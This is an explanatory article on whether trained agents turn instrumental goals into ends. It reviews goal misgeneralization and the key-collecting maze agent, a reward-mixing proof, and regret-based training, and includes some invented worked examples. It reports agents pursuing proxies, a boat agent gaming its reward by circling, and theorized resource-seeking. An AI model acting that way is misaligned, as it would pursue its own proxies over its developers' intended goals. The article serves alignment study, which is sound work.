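# Empirical signs of terminalized instrumental goals in trained agents and language models

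## What a terminalized instrumental goal is and what would count as a sign of one

A terminalized instrumental goal is a goal that an agent first pursued as a means to something else and now pursues for its own sake. The idea is part of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Developers usually reward a system for a result and let it find a way to achieve it. If a step toward that result becomes a goal in its own right, the system may keep pursuing it even when doing so no longer helps achieve the result, or makes the result worse.

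A terminal goal, or end, is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom calls it a final goal in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal, or means, is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach an end. Terminalization occurs when a learned agent comes to pursue a former instrumental goal as a terminal goal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the distinction with a woman named Alice who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Eating them is an end if she simply enjoys them more, and a means if she eats them because she believes they are good for her health, in which case she may dislike the taste. The choice looks the same either way. We can extend the example to a case where Alice began eating vegetables purely for her health, but years later chooses them over an ice cream she knows to be just as healthy.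 She may have come to like them, which would be terminalization, or she may be acting out of habit. An onlooker can't tell which from the choice alone, and much of the difficulty in judging AI systems is of this kind.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary cleaning robot. Its developers reward it for a clean floor, but it acquires the goal of sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible. In training, sweeping always cleans the floor, so the robot scores well. Once in use, it discovers that it can scatter the dust back onto the floor and sweep again, and it does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports similar-looking behavior in a real agent, which earned reward only for opening chests but kept collecting keys it had no use for.

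Excess pursuit is the pursuit of a means past the point where it helps achieve the end. The term describes the behavior without assuming an explanation for it.

### How training produces goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent is in some state of its environment and takes an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the reward function assigns a number to what happens. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Most methods also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. The agent therefore maximizes the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for about 5.9 if it is five steps away and about 3.5 if it is ten steps away. The value of a state is the expected sum from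 that state onwards. A state can have no reward and a high value, as when the agent stands beside a locked chest with the key in hand. Such a state is a mere means, while an end has reward itself. An agent with a terminalized goal acts as if the value of a means were reward. Discounting also penalizes detours, because each useless step delays the real reward.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, then train it with reinforcement learning. In outcome-based training, they give the model tasks such as mathematics or programming problems and reward it for the final result, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests. In the simplest form, the model receives one reward at the end of a long transcript in which it may have searched, taken notes and checked its answer three times. If it succeeds, the update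 makes the whole transcript more likely, including the unnecessary third check. Over many tasks, the steps that often help should be reinforced most, but harmless, unnecessary steps can be reinforced too. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, describes a hypothetical future model trained mostly this way on video games, mathematics, coding and computer use, with automatic checks on some tasks and AI graders on others.

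Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues something other than what training rewarded. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show it in an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they swapped in a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles while its reward became increasingly negative. Following the partner was a proxy goal, which called for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. The misleading partner created a distinguishing situation, where the two goals call for different actions.

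Not every such case is terminalization. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by which goal the behaviour is consistent with, and say explicitly that the model need not represent that goal internally or desire it. Many proxies were also never a means to the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, although yellowness had marked the target in training without helping the agent reach it.

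### Where the claim comes from

Hubinger and colleagues begin by distinguishing the objective that training uses to select a system from the objective that the trained system itself uses to search among possible actions, if it does search. Developers set the training objective directly, but they cannot write the system's own objective, because training selects systems by their output and does not rule out any objective that produces good output in training.

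They make the point with a button and a lamp. In training, pressing the button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later, and nothing else does. Training rewards lamplight. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will behave identically, and nobody watching them in that environment could tell which is which. (The authors add that the delay does carry information about the reward itself: it arrives with the light, so it must come from the lamp. A learner could in principle work this out. The observer of the finished system still cannot.)

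The authors argue that training could instill the means as goals, even when the rewarded result could itself be learned, because this saves computation. A system that pursued only the result would have to work out each time which steps lead to it, whereas a system that already has the useful steps as goals can put its effort into planning. They offer evolution as a parallel. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas pain gives it an immediate reason to avoid the injury. The saving depends on a fairly stable link between the means and the result, and the authors expect the pressure to grow in complex environments, which require more computation and offer more candidate means. They do not expect the evolutionary analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and that caution seems right,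 since the analogy makes the mechanism imaginable but does little to show how often it operates in neural networks.

Their labels are easy to confuse. The sweeping robot, whose goal is a means to the rewarded result, is their example of "side-effect alignment". They use "instrumental alignment" for the reverse, such as a robot whose goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. That robot cleans floors only until it finds an easier source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant.

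Terminalization in the strict sense requires that the sweeping robot once swept for the sake of a clean floor and later swept for the sake of sweeping. But the robot may have had sweeping as an end from the moment it had any goal, even though sweeping was only a means for its developers. An experiment that examines only the finished agent cannot distinguish these histories. It can show at most that the agent now treats as an end something that training rewarded only as a means.

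Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by asking which goals would survive a wide variety of tasks. They assume that a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Accidental correlations, such as the target being yellow, tend to break as training takes in more tasks. But many real tasks require the agent to acquire resources, so training may reinforce this repeatedly until the agent pursues resources as a goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues remark that it is no coincidence that these subgoals overlap with the goals training reinforces, since what earns reward on many training tasks will be useful afterwards for roughly the same reasons. The correlation with reward need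 not be perfect. A policy could learn the goal with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it did not earn reward, so an agent that stops acquiring resources in a familiar case where they are useless might still acquire them in an unfamiliar one.

The argument's weak point is an objection that Kokotajlo raises against all proxy goals. The goals developers intend and the goals in their written instructions also correlate well with reward, so why would training not produce one of those? Neither the computation argument nor the correlation argument answers this. They make it plausible that a trained agent would pursue useful means as ends, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

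### Explanations that compete with terminalization

An agent may keep pursuing a useless means for several reasons. Ngo and colleagues discuss faulty rewards and fixation on the feedback mechanism alongside resource-seeking, and Kokotajlo treats the score, the pretraining text and vague written goals as separate sources of what a model ends up pursuing. The table lists the main possible explanations for any case of excess pursuit.

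| Explanation | What it claims | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminalization | The agent now pursues the means for its own sake | It finds new routes to the means and gives up reward for it |
| Habit | A cue sets off a learned response, whatever that now achieves | The response follows the cue and fails when the route changes |
| Situations that training never covered | The agent never met a case where the means was useless | A little training on such cases removes the excess |
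| Reward paid for the means itself | Training rewarded the means directly | The reward function or the graders' scores show it |
| Means that cost nothing in training | Surplus pursuit lost no reward, so nothing removed it | The excess shrinks once the means has a price |
| Associations from pretraining | The model reproduces a pattern from its training text | The model does the same before any reinforcement learning |
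| Unclear instructions | The model takes the extra work to be part of the request | A plainer instruction stops it |
| Pursuit of the score | The model does what it expects a grader to reward | The behaviour shifts when the stated scoring shifts |

The rows overlap, because a gap in training can leave an agent with a habit, with the means as an end in itself, or with a false belief that the means is still useful. Reward for the means itself is a different kind of rival explanation, because the developers made the mistake and the agent learned exactly what they rewarded. Marklund and colleagues prove, for a small artificial environment, that even a slight reward of this kind can make the best available policy stay at the means forever and never reach the end.

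Some apparent signs of a terminalized instrumental goal are easy to rule out. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten sample dialogues in which it had to request two unknown numbers before evaluating an expression. Given 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. This is excess pursuit of information, but nobody had rewarded the model on this task, and the pattern in the prompt explains the question.

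### Weighing an observation

The rule for weighing an observation between two explanations is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how plausible the first explanation was, relative to the second, before the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

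In an invented example, a game agent keeps collecting tokens after they have stopped being useful, and the only possible explanations are terminalization and habit. Before the observation, the odds of terminalization are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The probability of continued collecting is 0.9 under terminalization and 0.8 under habit, since the tokens are still there to trigger the old response. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.125 ≈ 0.28, and the probability of terminalization rises from 20% to about 22%. The behaviour is weak evidence, even if it looks striking on video, because it is likely under both explanations. If its probability under habit had been 0.1, the likelihood ratio would have been 9 and the probability of terminalization would have risen to about 69%.

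Repeating the test helps less than one might hope. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would together bring the probability to about 45%. But ten runs of one agent past the same tokens are far from independent, because a habit that appears in the first run will probably appear in the other nine.

When there are several rival explanations, the denominator is the average of the probabilities they give the observation, weighted by their prior plausibility. Suppose terminalization still starts at the invented 20%, and the rivals are habit, which predicts the observation at 0.1, and unclear instructions, which predicts it at 0.9. If the rivals are equally plausible, the average is 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.8, so the probability of terminalization rises to about 31%. An experiment can therefore nearly rule out habit without making terminalization much more likely.

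Langosco and colleagues build a comparison of this kind into their definition of goal misgeneralization. They compare how probable an agent's path through an environment would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions, with how probable it would be under a fixed policy with no goal, averaged over many policies. In a small gridworld, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorized one route and went wrong from a new starting point. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. The calculation also can't distinguish an agent that steers towards something as an end from one that mistakenly takes it to be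 useful, since both are goal-directed.

Ngo and colleagues give the strictest criterion for terminalization in a note. On a strict reading of their definition, a goal counts as terminal only if the agent pursues it even when it is not instrumentally useful. An observation meets this criterion convincingly when simpler explanations would have predicted something else. A gap in training is a less plausible explanation if the agent has had every chance to learn that the means is now useless. Adding a penalty for acquiring the means tests whether the agent acquired more than it needed only because there was no penalty. Habit is harder to rule out, and the most telling result would be an agent that finds its usual route blocked and works out another way to the same useless thing. All of this evidence is behavioural, but for Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system optimizes for anything depends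 on its internal structure. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without optimizing for anything.

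## Measuring how far the pursuit exceeds its use: the key-collecting agent

We can call a pursuit excessive only if we know how much of it an agent that wanted just the final goal would have done. Nobody knows this for most tasks, but a program can calculate it exactly for a small maze, so the agent that kept collecting keys is the easiest case for learning the method.

### Barnett's proposal

Matthew Barnett proposed the experiment in 2019, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. An agent moves around a maze containing keys and chests. When it steps onto a key, the key goes into its inventory, which has no limit. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up the key. If the agent reaches a chest without a key, it walks over it. It earns reward only for opening chests.

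In the training mazes, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful. The agent will usually come across a chest on its way to the next key, so going after keys should score well. The test mazes have many keys and few chests. Barnett expected an agent that had adopted key-collecting as its goal to spend the test gathering keys and earn little or no reward. He compared this goal to the human craving for calories, which persists even though calories are no longer scarce.

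He also suggested how to tell whether this had happened. The test mazes should be much larger than any in training. If the agent still crossed them comfortably and took many keys but opened few chests, incompetence would not explain the result. He also proposed hard-coding two agents for comparison, one with the best possible policy for collecting keys and one with the best possible policy for opening chests. If the trained agent behaves more like the key collector, it has probably learned the wrong goal. This comparison is the most useful part of the proposal because it provides a baseline for judging whether the agent collects too many keys.

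The experiment might not have worked. An agent that can see the whole maze could learn to go to the nearest key, then to the nearest chest, and so on. That policy would also do well in the test mazes, so the experiment would have found no excess key collecting.

### The experiment

Langosco and colleagues built the maze by adapting a game from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. Their agent was a feedforward neural network that took in only the current picture of the game and put out a probability for each action. It had no memory of earlier frames, but the picture showed the keys it was carrying as icons in the top right corner.

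They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates the value V(s) of each state s. After each step the method checks how the outcome compares with the critic's estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state the agent has moved to. A positive δ means that the step turned out better than the critic expected. PPO combines the δ of an action with those of the steps after it, giving later steps less weight, and calls the total the action's advantage, A. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To stop one batch of experience from changing the policy too much, it takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability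 to its old one and maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, the range that Langosco and colleagues used. The method therefore gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round.

The formula for δ shows how training can reinforce key-collecting without rewarding it directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that early in training the critic estimates the value of the square next to a key at 0.3 chests, since the agent still often wanders off, and the value of having the key at 0.5. Picking up the key earns no reward, but δ is 0 + 0.999 × 0.5 − 0.3 ≈ 0.2, so the actor becomes more likely to pick up keys. The effect fades once the critic's estimate for the square accounts for the pickup. The critic plays no part in choosing actions, so a high estimate for keys would not by itself make the trained agent fetch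 one.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. At test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several training runs with different random seeds. They describe the agent as trying to collect as many keys as it can while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it may have learned this partly because collecting keys and opening chests went together in training, and the agent succeeds at collecting keys more often.

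They published this description with example pictures and videos and a graph of average return. They did not publish a count of surplus keys or the comparison with hard-coded agents that Barnett had asked for, so readers have only words like "routinely" instead of a rate.

The graph shows a much lower return in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but some of that fall may have come from the test mazes having less reward available. Whichever is scarcer, keys or chests, limits how many chests the agent can open, and that limit may differ between the two sets of mazes. Langosco and colleagues do not give the best possible return for the test mazes, so it is unclear how much of the fall this explains.

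### Counting surplus keys on a small map

A made-up map with four keys and two chests shows what the missing comparison would involve. The agent starts at the end of a straight corridor. Key A is 3 steps along, chest 1 is at 6 steps, key B at 9 and chest 2 at 12. A dead-end side passage branches off at key B, with key C 5 steps in and key D 10 steps in.

An agent that wants only to open chests walks straight down the corridor, taking key A, opening chest 1, taking key B and opening chest 2. An agent that behaves as Langosco and colleagues describe turns into the side passage at key B, collects keys C and D, comes back, and reaches chest 2 at step 32. A pure key collector opens chest 1 only because the chest is in its way. It also takes all four keys, but then has no reason to leave the side passage.

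With one unit of reward per chest and a discount factor of 0.999, the value Langosco and colleagues used, the three agents score as follows.

| Agent | Keys taken | Chests opened at step | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for chests | 2 | 6 and 12 | 0.994 + 0.988 = 1.982 |
| All keys before the last chest | 4 | 6 and 32 | 0.994 + 0.968 = 1.963 |
| Best possible for keys | 4 | 6 | 0.994 |

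The agent that takes all the keys first has two surplus keys, walks 20 extra steps and loses about 0.02 of a chest. It takes as many keys as the key collector but earns 99% of what the chest opener earns. Barnett's comparison therefore needs both the key count and the reward, since someone who looked only at reward would find almost nothing wrong with this agent.

For mazes of different sizes, a proportion is more useful than a raw count:

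excess = (K − K\*) / (K_max − K\*)

K is the number of keys the trained agent takes before it opens its last chest, K\* is the number the best chest-opening agent takes on the same map, and K_max is the number of keys within reach. The result is 0 for an agent that takes no more keys than the best agent and 1 for an agent that takes every key within reach. On the small map, the agent in the middle row scores (4 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1.

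K\* has to be calculated, because it is not always the number of chests. If key C had been in the corridor between B and chest 2, the best chest opener would have picked it up without a detour and finished with a spare. Keys taken after the last chest has been opened should not count as excess either, since they don't delay opening any chest.

Some detours for keys are also useful and shouldn't be counted as excess. Suppose an agent holds one key, with a second key 3 steps to its left and two chests side by side 20 and 21 steps to its right. If it goes straight to the chests, it opens one at step 20, has to walk back for the other key, and opens the second at step 67. If it fetches the key first, it opens them at steps 26 and 27. The detour gets both chests open 40 steps sooner, although on video the agent might seem to be hoarding keys.

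A program can settle such cases by trying every sensible order of keys and chests, of which the four-key map has only 48. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) did this for its own version of the game.

### What a detour costs

With a discount factor of 0.999, each wasted step takes 0.1% off the reward still to come. A 20-step delay multiplies a chest's reward by 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.980, a loss of about 2%. For the same delay, the loss would be 18% with a discount factor of 0.99 and 88% with 0.9.

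Training probably gave the agent a strong incentive to find keys and chests, but very little incentive to take them in the best order. The training mazes always had enough chests to use up every key, so the worst the agent could do with keys was collect them too early. If it fetched a second key before opening its first chest, and so opened that chest 20 steps late and the next one on time, it lost 2% of the reward from the first chest, or about 1% of the reward from both. Missing a chest would have lost fifty times as much reward. Such small differences were also hard to detect in each update, because reward varied much more from maze to maze and between lucky and unlucky moves.

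Giving up reward for a means is one of the more telling signs of terminalization, but this agent gave up very little, and its training barely penalized such waste. The observation is therefore weaker evidence that the agent cared about keys. But the weak penalty does not explain why the agent's detours led to keys. If the agent had merely been indifferent to small delays, it should have gone for chests first about as often as for keys, so something drew it to keys in particular.

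One can also ask how much a key would have to be worth to the agent for the detour on the small map to pay. The answer depends on when the episode ends. If it ends as soon as the last chest opens, the agent must collect keys C and D beforehand or never have them, and the detour pays if it values each key at more than about 0.01 chests. If the episode continues, the agent could open chest 2 at step 12 and fetch the keys afterwards, only six steps later than it otherwise would. It would then have to value each key at about 1.7 chests to prefer taking them first. The same path could come from an agent with a trivial liking for keys or from one that prefers them to chests, and the published description of the game does not give the rule that would decide between the two. (The calculation also assumes an agent that weighs its options accurately, which may be generous to a network trained in this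 way.)

The discount factor also helps in interpreting the published graph. A chest's reward loses half its value only after a delay of about 693 steps, so a few detours could not have caused a large fall in return. If the graph shows undiscounted return, as such graphs often do, delay could not have contributed at all. Either the test mazes offered less reward or the agent left chests unopened. The agent did sometimes leave chests unopened, for instance when it spent the rest of an episode going after the key icons in its own inventory.

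### What drew the agent to the keys

The experiment establishes that a trained agent can competently and systematically pursue a means beyond the point where it is useful. The agent found its way through unfamiliar mazes, picked up keys and opened chests with them, so it had not simply broken down. It consistently erred towards collecting more keys, which is excess pursuit, although nobody has published the size of the excess.

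The case for terminalization is much weaker. In training, every key the agent picked up could open a chest, so the agent may still expect each key to open one and want keys only for that purpose. If so, it would behave in the test mazes much like an agent that wants keys for their own sake. The observed behavior is about equally likely under both explanations, so it barely helps to distinguish them. An agent that had learned to respond to the sight of a key would also behave in much the same way.

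The agent may instead be collecting keys only as a means of opening chests. When *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) first described the experiment on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that the agent's goal might be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. That would be a crude plan for opening chests, but by the calculation above it could have lost the agent very little reward in training. The two explanations predict different behavior once the last key is gone. An agent with the crude plan should go straight to the remaining chests, while one that mainly pursues keys would have little reason to hurry. Recording the time between the last key and the next chest would be an easy test, but Langosco and colleagues do not report it.

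Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that wanted above all to have keys would avoid chests whenever it could. This agent opened them, which rules out that version of terminalization. If it had come to value keys for their own sake, it more likely valued picking them up than owning them, and it probably valued chests as well.

No exact replication of the keys experiment seems to have appeared. The closest later work is by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who report the average number of keys their agents carried in mazes with at most three chests to open. They take an average above three as a sign of over-collecting. This average measures surplus keys only roughly, since an agent can also raise it by picking up useful keys early and holding them longer.

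Other researchers have repeated the sibling experiments. Shah and colleagues reproduced one in which an agent had always found a coin at the end of a level during training. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simpler version of the yellow-line maze, in which the first agent trained also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The researchers then trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes. Their results suggest that the agents detected the target through one colour channel, that the choice of channel was arbitrary, and that retraining with only a different random seed could reverse a preference. Key-collecting may be more consistent across training runs, because keys were useful in training while the colour of the line was incidental.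 But Langosco and colleagues do not say how many key-collecting agents they trained, so it is unknown how often the same training would produce an agent that collects more keys than it can use.

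## Checking what training paid for and which situations it covered

An agent may keep collecting keys because its reward function rewarded them directly, or because the agent rarely encountered mazes in training where extra keys were useless. Anyone who suspects a terminalized goal should check both possibilities, starting with the reward function, because developers can usually read it or at least run it on the behaviour in question.

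### When the reward includes the means

Marklund and colleagues designed a three-state environment to show how much harm a small error in the reward can do. In the "common state" the agent earns nothing. Each attempt to leave has a small probability p of taking it to the "instrumental goal", where it loses 1 unit of reward per step. It can stay there or move on to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state.

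The best policy keeps moving. If M is 100 and p is 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields 99 units of reward, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal and receives −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer slightly confuses reward with value and trains the agent on

r̂ = (1 − w)r + wV

where r is the real reward of a state, V is its value and w is the degree of mixing. Value here means the reward, over and above the long-run average, that the best policy can expect from that state onwards. The table shows the result for w = 0.05, with value measured relative to the common state.

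| State | Real reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The mixed reward looks almost the same as the real one, but under it a full round earns about 104 units in 102 steps, or 1.02 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 3.9 per step. An agent that maximizes the mixed reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets the lowest possible real reward. With these numbers, any w above about 0.02 has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, this happens once M is large enough and p is small enough.

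The environment is so sensitive because the agent cannot return often to the high-reward state and can stay indefinitely in a state with high value but low reward. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments with these two features, but they leave a general theorem to future work.

Someone watching this agent might diagnose terminalization, but the designer's error explains everything it does, and nothing need have changed in the agent itself.

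Designers sometimes deliberately reward progress toward a goal because it speeds up learning. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished the lap.

The error can also come from learning a reward function from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of a game may prefer the one in which the player gets closer to winning, even if neither player has scored. The usual learning method assumes that people prefer the clip that already contains more reward, so it treats the promising position as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step from the same state, and people choose by reward plus anticipated value, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture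 of reward and value. They interpret a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues as an example of this error. The experiment used the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Researchers can detect this kind of error by taking the situation in which the excess appears and using the training reward function to score both the agent's behaviour and the same behaviour without the excess. If the behaviour with the excess scores higher, the reward explains the excess. If it scores lower, the agent is pursuing something that the reward function does not favour in that situation. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction between a misspecified reward, on which the misbehaving agent scores well, and goal misgeneralization, in which it scores poorly. Their key-collecting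 agent is a case of goal misgeneralization, since detours for surplus keys could only lower its reward.

The comparison should be based on the reward used in training. For a language model, that reward may be a score from another model, which may give higher scores for visible effort even if the developer's written description of the task doesn't mention it.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

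If the reward function is sound, the next check is how often training put the agent in a distinguishing situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this precisely for levels, where a level is one fixed layout of a game. V(π, θ) is the expected discounted reward of a policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and Ṽ(π, θ) is the same quantity under the proxy goal.

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal: argmax Ṽ(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V(π, θ).
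- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible result for the intended goal: V(π, θ) < max V − C for some π in argmax Ṽ.

These definitions treat the two goals differently because they are meant to identify whether training in a level can ever discourage pursuit of the proxy. In a non-distinguishing level it can't, since an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns the maximum reward. In a distinguishing level it may, but only if the agent happens to pursue the proxy in a way that earns less than the maximum reward.

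When C is greater than zero, some levels fit neither definition, because pursuing the proxy loses some reward there, but never more than C. Many key mazes are like this, because fetching keys too early causes only a short delay.

### How pursuit of a proxy can survive training

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what could happen if it finds any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is that if

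α ≤ ε

then some policy is within ε of the best in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best result there.

The proof constructs such a policy. In every non-distinguishing level it pursues the proxy perfectly, which by definition also earns the maximum reward. In every distinguishing level it pursues the proxy in one of the costly ways, where it can lose at most 1, the entire reward. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

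(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

which is no more than ε. Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, that training tolerates a shortfall of 2%, that 90% of levels after deployment are distinguishing, and that C is 0.5. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, so it passes, and then loses more than 0.45 in use.

The bound assumes that the proxy can cost the agent everything in a distinguishing level. If it costs only c on average, the loss in training is αc, and the policy passes whenever αc ≤ ε. Rare situations and cheap mistakes therefore have the same effect. A detour that wastes 2% of a level's reward could survive a tolerance of 2% even if every training level allowed such detours. Counting distinguishing levels is not enough, then, and an evaluator also needs to know what the excess cost in each of them. (Pursuit that costs nothing at all in training is the limiting case.)

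The theorem shows that the bad policy is a possible result of training, but not that it is the more likely one. A policy that pursues the intended goal passes the same test with a smaller loss, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they do not model which policies training tends to favour. ε stands for whatever shortfall the training method leaves, and a developer cannot look it up for a real training run.

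### How much coverage the keys needed

The original key collector trained on no mazes of the kind used to test it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the game so they could vary the share of such mazes in training. A mouse moves around a 13-by-13 maze, and the episode ends after 128 steps or once the mouse has opened as many chests as the keys allow. Mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests were the non-distinguishing levels, and mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests were the distinguishing ones. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of training, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and the researchers tested every agent on mazes with 10 keys.

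The classification is approximate. In some mazes with 10 keys, the surplus keys lie on the shortest path through the chests, so collecting them takes no extra steps. Walls can also make some keys or chests unreachable. The actual share of distinguishing levels was therefore somewhat lower than the nominal share.

Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random in fixed proportions, the agents misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys. Below that share they still did well in mazes with 3 keys, so they had learned the game. The table compares this result with two other games from the same experiments and with CoinRun, the platform game in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin.

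| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
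| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Reach the end of the level | 2% (smaller shares untested) | Langosco and colleagues |

Langosco and colleagues report that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more randomization helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2% randomization as preventing goal misgeneralization, which is a slightly stronger claim than the original paper makes.

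The share of distinguishing levels a game needed is a poor measure of how strongly its agent was attached to a proxy. Cheese on a Dish needed only 1%, although the researchers had repeated the dish's position in six channels of the mouse's input to encourage the agent to follow it. The games also differ in their graphics, the length of training and how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward, while a mouse that fetches too many keys may only open its chests late, so each distinguishing level should do more to correct the CoinRun agent. That could help explain why CoinRun needed 2% and the keys game 10%, but a mouse that sits in the corner in Cheese in the Corner also loses the whole reward, and that game needed about 10% as well.

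The kind of variety matters too. Shah and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with the cheese placed at random within a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

These results also show that agents can keep collecting useless keys after seeing many of them in training, so the coverage explanation can't simply be that they have never seen one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each agent for 400 million steps, which by their settings means about 3 million mazes. When 1% of the mazes had more keys than chests, an agent would have played around 31,000 of that kind, and agents at that share still misgeneralized. Those mazes were too rare, or the agents lost too little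 reward in them, for training to change what the agents did.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

A developer may suspect that training missed some situations without knowing which ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested training methods that look for levels with high regret, meaning the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent currently earns there. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret in exactly the levels where pursuing the proxy loses reward, so these methods should find those levels and present them more often. In theory, if an adversary always chose the levels with the highest regret, any policy within ε of the lowest achievable regret would also be within ε of the best reward in every mix of levels.

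In practice, the results for keys and chests depended on how the method estimated regret. ACCEL, the most flexible method, stores high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them. When a program supplied the exact best possible reward for each maze, ACCEL withstood misgeneralization at every share above zero that was tested, down to one maze in 100,000. When ACCEL had to estimate that reward from the highest reward the agent had earned in the maze, it did worse than ordinary training.

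This happens because chests are rare in the mazes with surplus keys, so the agent seldom earns a high reward there by chance. If the agent has never done well in a maze, the estimate of the best available result stays close to the agent's poor one, and the method is unlikely to return to that maze. An evaluator who judges excess by comparing an agent with its own best past performance could miss it for the same reason, which is another argument for calculating the best policy independently where possible.

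Even with a good estimate of regret, a method can't find levels it has no way of producing. When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could change the numbers of keys and chests.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

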